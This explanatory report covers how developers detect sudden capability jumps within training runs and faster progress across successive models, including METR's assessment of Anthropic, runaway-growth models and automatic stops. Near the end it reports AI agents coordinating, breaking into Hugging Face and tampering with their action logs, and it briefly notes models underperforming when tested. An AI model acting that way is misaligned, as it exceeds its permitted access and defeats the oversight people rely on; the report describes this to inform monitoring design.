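Shortening the interval between tests from 100 steps to 10 makes the alarm sound 80 steps earlier, but testing at every step gains only four more, because most of the remaining delay is the time the test takes to run. If the test took as long as five steps, the alarm would sound at step 1,025 with an interval of ten. The team could also pause training while each test runs, but pausing for as long as 30 steps after every ten would make the whole run take four times as long.

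Frequent testing helps even more with small, lasting gains, because the rule needs many results to detect them. The cumulative sum takes about 1,020 steps on average to detect a gain of one standard deviation with tests every 100 steps, and about 130 with tests every ten. Testing every ten steps also creates ten times as many chances for a false alarm. Raising *h* to about 7.3 offsets this and increases the delay to only about 175 steps. These figures assume that the noise is independent from test to test, which is less realistic for checkpoints only ten steps apart.

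The bigger obstacle is the number of attempts each test requires. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 per test. The programming runs in *RL Grokking Recipe* used 768 training attempts per step, so a test of that size would take as many attempts as about 21 training steps. Testing every 100 steps would increase the total number of attempts by about a fifth, and testing every ten steps would triple it.

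### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

Many teams could run a small test every few steps and a thorough one only when the small test suggests an abrupt gain. The small test might measure the log-likelihood of known correct answers. The thorough one might involve thousands of attempts, with people reading some of the answers.

The small test can use a low threshold because the thorough test will reject most of its false alarms. If a team tracks ten independent metrics with *h* at 3, a false alarm triggers the thorough test about once every 12 rounds. If the thorough test uses fresh attempts and wrongly confirms 1% of these alarms, a false alarm passes both tests only about once every 1,200 rounds. The small test detects a gain of one standard deviation in 6.4 rounds instead of 10.4, though this is usually a larger gain than one standard deviation on the thorough test. *Active multi-fidelity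 Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) adapts the Bayesian method to choose between measurements that take fewer or more resources as results come in.

The scheme fails if the small test can't detect the ability, so the team still needs some thorough tests on a fixed schedule. The team can also save checkpoints more often than it tests them. Testing the saved checkpoints after an alarm will show when the gain began and how steep it was, though it won't make the alarm earlier.

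Another proposal is to test more often as a run approaches the level of the best existing model, since abilities beyond that level are the least familiar. For example, a team that expects to reach that level at step 100,000 might wait a tenth of the remaining steps before each test, but never fewer than 100. It would run about 54 tests by then, compared with 1,000 if it tested every 100 steps.

The saving comes from testing rarely at the start, but some important gains happen early. AlphaZero's early burst of chess learning was over within the first 60,000 steps of a million-step run. The same schedule, spread over that whole run, would have placed its first test at step 100,000. Compute used is also an unreliable guide to how close a model is to the frontier, because a better training method can get it there with less. A model that scores well above its predecessor at the same compute is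 a good reason to shorten the interval, whatever the schedule.

### Safety buffers and official rules

The alarm should sound before a model reaches a dangerous level, because its ability can keep growing until the next result arrives. Suppose a team must act before the pass rate on a dangerous task reaches 50%, and in earlier runs the rate never rose by more than 4 percentage points per 100 steps. If the team tests every 100 steps and each test takes up to 30 steps to run, the model could gain 5.2 points between the start of one test and the result of the next. If better prompts and tools have added up to 10 points in the past, and measurement error is 2 points, the team should set the alarm at about 33%. It may need to be lower still, because a model may perform below its ability when tested.

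This buffer works only if gains are no faster than those the team has already seen. A jump from 1% to 90% in 50 steps could cross the buffer between two tests. To catch a jump like that, the team needs a measure that changes earlier, such as a count of rare successes.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes both buffers and two-stage testing. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter is for the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they may define by time, training compute or stage of development. The results can lead to a broader or full assessment, and the company must complete a full one before putting the model on the market. Each company must justify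 its trigger points, but the code sets no maximum interval between the lighter tests.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for gains in ability after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. It doesn't set the size of the margin. Once a model is on the market, the company must review its safety framework at least every 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code's text, companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will be on the market within a month.

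Developers' policies differ widely on how often to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests as a subject these policies cover, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 policies it rated 10% or less for test frequency. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying intervals in both time and compute. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising a test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Microsoft promised to retest models at least every six months to see whether fine-tuning and new tools had made them more capable. The ratings cover written commitments, and companies may test more or less often than they promise.

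Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned the top score. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and includes Risk Reports with their own rules on scope and timing. The research organisation GovAI reviewed an earlier version of the new policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It considered the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

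Even a precisely defined interval can be too long. If a policy requires a test each time compute grows fourfold, a run could gain much of its capability between tests. In the worked example of an ordinary RL curve, going from 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate from 0.28 to 0.52, 60% of the gain from the whole run. Three or six months is longer still relative to the programming runs with abrupt gains, in which 1,000 steps took about three days. Intervals that long are better suited to tracking progress from one model to the next.

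## Detecting faster progress across successive models

AI can speed up AI research without making any single training run look unusual. If AI systems help a developer's researchers find better training methods, the next run may still have an ordinary S-shaped reward curve, but with a higher ceiling. An engineer who compared each run only with a forecast from its own early points would miss the acceleration. Detecting it requires plotting the capabilities of finished models against their completion dates.

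A plot of progress across successive models has few points, because a developer finishes only a handful of major models a year, while a single training run can supply hundreds of checkpoints. The models also differ so much in ability that one test rarely measures them all well.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index combines many benchmarks, some easy and some hard, into a single score. A well-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index built from mathematics benchmarks. It uses a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that began with school and aptitude tests. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is:

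1 / (1 + e^(−*a_j* · (*θ_i* − *b_j*)))

Here *θ_i* is the model's ability and *b_j* is the question's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a_j*, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. With *a_j* fixed at 1, this is the Elo formula in different units, with questions in place of opponents. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best match all the recorded answers.

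The table shows two questions with a discrimination of 1.

| Model's ability | Easy question (difficulty 0) | Hard question (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy question separates the two weakest models well and the two strongest hardly at all, while the hard question does the opposite. The models in between get some questions of each kind right, and their results determine how much the two questions differ in difficulty. An old model and a new one can therefore be placed on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

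The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescaled its mathematics scores to match the ECI, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A harder problem is that a point at the top of the scale may represent less progress than a point lower down. Suppose models gained 15 points a year up to a score of 150 and 29 points a year after that. If a point above 150 represents half as much progress as one below, the later pace is equivalent to 14.5 of the lower points a year, and progress has not accelerated. We can rule this out only if the fit's assumptions about difficulty are right.

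METR's time horizon avoids arbitrary units by measuring task length as the time human experts need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says the length of task that AI systems can reliably handle now doubles every four months instead of every seven, which is eightfold growth per year instead of 3.3-fold. But METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because the test had too few longer tasks.

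### Which curve fits the trend?

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
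|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant for each of two kinds of model |
| Line with an optional break | One or two straight sections | Constant, or changes once |
| Logarithmic bend | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t₀*)^*p* | Rises as a power of time |
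| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^*ct* | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t₀* − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *t₀* |

A curve that can bend will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so a better fit is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The researchers therefore used cross-validation to test how well each curve predicted later models. They fitted the curve to the early models, measured its error on the models of the next six months, added one more model to the fit, and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a developer that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster when it isn't.

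Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. It fits one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so acceleration would be hard to detect.

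Epoch AI could not determine which growth law the trend follows, because several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well. An invented example shows why this is difficult. The table gives the gain in index points since the start for a quadratic curve, 2.5*t* + 2.5*t*², and a hyperbolic one, 180 / (6 − *t*) − 30.

| Year | Quadratic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
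| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 |
| 6 | 105 | No finite value |

One curve describes steady acceleration and the other runaway growth, but they stay within one point of each other for three years. Nobody could use a dozen noisy scores to choose between them.

A change of method can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to AI research. Reasoning models came from such a change, with heavier use of RL and more computation for each answer. The speedup may also wear off. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown by a factor of about 10 a year, compared with about 3 before 2024, and projects that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best, so progress on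 other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### One model above the line

Claude Mythos Preview led to an argument over how much a single data point can prove. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 5, 2026, scored about 153 on the ECI scale, and Mythos Preview followed on April 7 with about 161. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which reads these scores off a graph, notes that an eight-point gain had previously taken about six months.

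The size of the implied acceleration depends on where the trend is assumed to bend. If it bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The second figure depends almost entirely on a single new model, so any luck or error in that model's score directly changes the slope.

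A developer can also produce one such point by training an unusually large model or making a single important discovery. Progress would then return to its old pace from a higher level. Six months after Mythos Preview, the best model would have been at about 169 on the old slope and about 175 on a slope of 29 points a year, and in April nobody could tell which it would be.

METR's plot, published in November, shows scores for models that Anthropic has built since Mythos but not released. These scores don't fit a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for the single step.

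A step and a bend can also happen together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's plot with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the bend came ten weeks later to give researchers time to put the new model to use. This also fits the points well, so some of the 1.9 may come from a step that will not be repeated. The commenter adds that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

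### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had data that outsiders lack. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

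METR used Anthropic's own scores for the unreleased models, on a version of the ECI called AECI, and did not test those models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) highlights a useful detail in the records, the date each model became available to most employees. These dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and mark when each model can start helping to build its successor.

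METR's main analysis compared AECI growth before and after October 2025 and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The problem of uneven points described above therefore widens the range more than the measured noise does, especially at the low end.

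When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for an acceleration at Anthropic.

METR also drew on other evidence in reaching its overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions are additive,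 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

The 80% figure is much weaker evidence than the 1.9-fold figure. METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic also redacted material that outsiders would need to check the 80% figure, including intermediate measures of progress and estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing information that could speed up other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

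According to EconoTimes, METR gave two more reasons its estimate might be too high. A developer that optimises for benchmarks can raise an index without a matching gain in other work, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The commenter dprkay suspects a bias in the opposite direction. Test writers make harder benchmarks in response to new models, and developers respond to those benchmarks, so an index might tend to produce straight lines however fast the underlying progress is.

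### A threshold at twice the old rate

A doubling in the rate of progress matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 describes this threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, two conditions must hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is responsible.

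In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

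METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

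An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether a developer has crossed a threshold of exactly two. The choice of baseline adds to the problem, because METR compared the present with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace before AI mattered. If Anthropic gained 15 points a year on average but once sustained 18, then 29 points a year is 1.9 times the first figure and only 1.6 times the second. A company could argue for months over which baseline to use. A policy that required action when the upper end of the interval passed two would avoid much of the argument, but it would also produce more false alarms.

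### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra gives a three-step argument that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first step separates the sources of progress. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better methods get more out of each unit of it. Suppose that a share *s* of past progress came from better methods, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, methods have to improve faster by a factor of:

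1 + 1/*s*

This is 3 if *s* is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step concerns experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

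If experiment compute follows its previous trend, effective labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Making methods progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

Finally, improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Labour therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that maintaining it for several months would now require each researcher to do everything perhaps ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. This is a far stronger claim than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one.

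Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to agree. But those reports came from Slack polls that people answered with emoji, and METR gave them little weight.

The second step is the most fragile. Under the same formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its old path halves the labour required, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that something like this has probably happened. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Some of that labour comes from new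 hires, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the increase is below half rather than 80%.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut this objection, because R&D compute also includes experiments that never become a finished model. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, while Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that only labour has accelerated, not compute growth. Outsiders would need Anthropic's figures for experiment compute to tell which is right.

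The disagreement also affects what a doubled pace implies about runaway improvement. If labour alone doubled the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't yet held AI-assisted research back much, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strictest theories of bottlenecks. Such a shortage could still slow progress later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

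### How late the signal comes

Detecting a change in the trend across successive models takes time, even when every assumption holds. Suppose the old slope is exactly 15 points a year, the new one is 29, a model appears every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The first model after the change will score only about 2.3 points above the old trend line, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

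To tell a bend from a one-off step, a team has to estimate the slope from the new models alone. The extra 14 points a year is 1.6 standard errors with three new models and 2.6 with four. Getting to four takes eight months under favourable conditions, not counting the time needed to test the models and publish the results.

Detection took longer in the real case. METR dates the faster trend from October 2025 but published its estimate thirteen months later, in November 2026, even with unusual access to internal data. People outside the company can use only released models, which may be a generation behind the ones its researchers use. Expert judgement did not make up for these limits. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

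So an index can confirm an acceleration but gives little warning of one. Earlier warning would require measuring what goes into research instead of the models it produces.

### Earlier and weaker signs

Small research tasks come first because evaluators can set them before a model has contributed to any real project. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another was to carry out open-ended research and write a report. However, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Success on such research tasks shows that a model could help with research, but in a real laboratory someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running. The tasks also become too easy, and Kinniment,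 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Code output rises once researchers start to use the models. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, although others at METR disagree. Even if research output grows only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double it. But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI systems may write longer code for the same job, or code for experiments that nobody would previously have thought worth running. Merged code is therefore a poor measure of how much a change affects research, though it is useful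 for spotting the change because a developer can count it every day.

Staff surveys are also quick, but people seem to be bad at judging their own productivity, and their answers depend on the question. In a survey of AI use at work by METR (2026), the median answers for how much AI tools had changed the value of people's work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the same people gave a median of 3 times for speed. Changes in the answers to one fixed question may be more useful than their level. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but they gave both figures in the same survey, so the 2025 figure relies on memory.

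In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but said the survey provided little evidence for it, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended adding other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress.

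Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything. Cotra's formula can be used to check such claims against the trend. Four times the labour would double the rate at which methods improve, and if methods account for half of progress, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. If an index showed no acceleration over the following year, that would count against the claim.

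Outsiders can track AI companies' revenue, but growth in combined revenue can speed up even when no single company is growing faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Over that period, each company's growth rate was fairly steady, at 3 to 4 times a year for OpenAI and about 10 times for Anthropic. The combined rate rose towards 10 because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. The same thing can happen on a capability index that pools several developers.

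Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research done by AI would measure the feedback more directly than an index does, and it could rise before any new model is finished. The compute figures could help settle the argument between Tadepalli and Davidson if they separated experiments from the training of finished models. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check these figures. During METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities work, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

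A developer could use these early signs to trigger thorough tests, as small tests do within a training run. If merged code doubles in a quarter while scores on research tasks also rise, the developer has enough reason to test the newest internal model immediately, rather than wait for three more models to confirm a bend in the trend.

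## Whether the warning leaves time to respond

People can only prevent an event if the alarm's lead time is longer than they need to confirm the alarm, decide what to do and do it:

time left = lead time − (time to confirm + time to decide + time to act)

If the result is negative, they can still limit the damage. The table gives a rough budget for each kind of event, and asterisks mark the figures that are assumptions.

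| | Jump within a run | Faster progress across models | Runaway improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 16 hours* | 22 months | 9 months* |
| Confirm | 2 hours* | 3 months | 3 months |
| Decide | 1 hour* | 12 months* | 1 month* |
| Act | A few minutes* | 6 months* | 1 month* |
| Time left | 13 hours | 1 month | 4 months |

The first column is based on the programming run whose pass rate stayed near zero for about 32 hours before it climbed. It assumes that an engineer is on call and that a count of rare successes triggers an alarm halfway through the plateau, about 16 hours before the climb. If the alarm sounds on Friday evening and nobody sees it until Monday morning, the climb will have begun almost two days earlier. Many alarms give no lead time at all.

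In the second column, the event is AI becoming able to carry out AI research projects that take people months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put this at mid-2028, based on tentative extrapolations of recent trends. The count starts in August 2026, when METR began its assessment of Anthropic, which it published twelve weeks later. After publication, the budget allows a year to pass a law and six months to set up an agency to enforce it, which leaves one month. A company that could decide within a month and act at once would have about a year and a half left.

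The third column applies only if the law and the agency already exist. Creating them would take twice as long as the whole lead time. The nine months come from a simple model of runaway growth.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let *A* be the capability of AI relative to its level today. Suppose that better AI improves AI faster:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1+*ε*)

The left side is the rate at which capability grows, *c* sets the starting pace, and *ε* is the strength of the feedback. If *ε* is zero, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *ε* is above zero, the percentage itself rises as capability grows. Starting from *A* = 1, the solution is:

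*A*(*t*) = (1 − *εct*)^(−1/*ε*)

The expression in brackets reaches zero when *t* is 1/(*εc*), and at that point *A* becomes infinite. With *c* at 1 per year and *ε* at 0.5, this happens after two years. The first doubling takes seven months, the second takes five, and the third takes three and a half.

| Time | Runaway growth | Exponential growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.08 |
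| 1 year | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.47 |
| 18 months | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

If each measurement of *A* has an error of 10%, the two curves are indistinguishable at six months. The gap reaches 20%, or twice the error, at about nine months, which leaves 15 months before growth becomes infinite.

But this assumes that the team knows exactly which exponential to compare with. If it has to estimate the starting pace from the same data, it could fit an exponential that roughly quadruples every year and stays within about 6% of the runaway curve for the whole first year. With one measurement every three months, the bend is not clearly larger than the noise until about month 15, which leaves the nine months in the table. By then, capability has reached seven times its starting level, and it would grow another fivefold during the five months that the table allows for a response.

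Hardly anyone expects a real system's capability to become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that even mathematically this is harder to achieve than the equation implies, because the equation treats the feedback as continuous, whereas a developer has to build a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

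The effect is large. Suppose the feedback is as strong as before, but capability rises only once every three months:

next *A* = *A* + 0.25 · *A*^1.5

With a minimum generation time, *A* is about 18 after two years, when the continuous version becomes infinite. It reaches about 92 six months later, so the minimum delays very fast growth but doesn't prevent it.

Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months look like the start of one, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require developers to report their generation times, because rapidly shrinking times would provide evidence that a rising index can't.

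A team can act before settling this question. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Economists have tried to work out whether *ε* is above zero. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

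return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled every year. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining quantity, how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

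Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current productivity gain per point at about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI over a period in which the company's models rose by 16 points, and 1.09^16 is about 4. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the acceleration wasn't self-sustaining over that period. They also expect the gain per point to be rising.

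Small changes in the inputs can reverse that conclusion. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and at 1.9 the threshold falls to about 8%. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the rate over those eight would have been 19% per point. Under Cotra's formula, however, four times the labour only doubles research effort, so the gain is about 4% per point. The calculation is more useful for showing which data developers should publish than for deciding whether a runaway has begun.

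Other models start from the point where AI has taken over the research completely. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would then reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

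The main objection is that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold the AI researchers back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading developers between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well extra labour can substitute for compute, but its two versions of the model give conflicting results. Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say that if they do, the limited data suggest software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI may get better at this, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation can go.

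Diminishing returns could also make an early speedup brief. Suppose training uses two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up while AI improved the first process and then slow down again. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief speedups like this, because AI is likely to help most where it is easy to check whether a change works.

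*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research as a whole. Making AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do helps less and less, because the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, at their old pace and in sequence with the rest, research could never go more than ten times as fast. To get past that limit, AI has to be able to do new kinds of task. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that it may be hard to divide research among a huge number of AI workers. This difficulty mattered less when researchers were scarce, so historical growth rates may be a poor guide to future growth.

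These limits make an endless runaway less likely, but several of them would still allow a tenfold speed-up.

### Stopping a run automatically

The fastest response is to let the monitoring software pause the run without waiting for a person to decide. This matters most when a jump could finish before anyone reads the alert. A pause is also easy to reverse, because engineers can resume from the last checkpoint after investigating the alarm.

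The delay from automatic stops depends mostly on how often the software stops the run by mistake. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, the team tests the model every hour, and a single metric gives a false alarm once every 931 tests, as in the standard cumulative-sum rule described earlier. If each false stop lasts six hours, the run will have two or three of them and finish about 15 hours late. If 100 independent metrics could each stop the run at the same threshold, there would be about 260 false stops, and the run would take 64 days longer.

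Automatic stops therefore make most sense for a few dangerous abilities with strict thresholds, while the other alarms go to a person. For those abilities, even a low chance that the alarm is real can justify a stop. If missing a real jump would do 1,000 times as much harm as a false stop, stopping is the better choice when more than about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

The monitoring software also has to be out of the model's reach. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents from OpenAI, which were supposed to be working in isolation on security tests, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A monitor that relies on records the model can edit might never raise an alarm.

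Pausing one run does little about faster progress across models, because the researchers and their AI systems carry on with everything else.

### Restricting a finished model

A developer can keep a checkpoint and limit who uses it. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Limiting access reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse a model, but it does much less to slow the feedback, because developers use their models in their own research before releasing them.

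A waiting period is meant to slow the feedback itself. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and would let an agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that the company may extend it over time.

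The effect of a fixed wait depends on how long the loop takes without it:

| Time around the loop | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 180 days |
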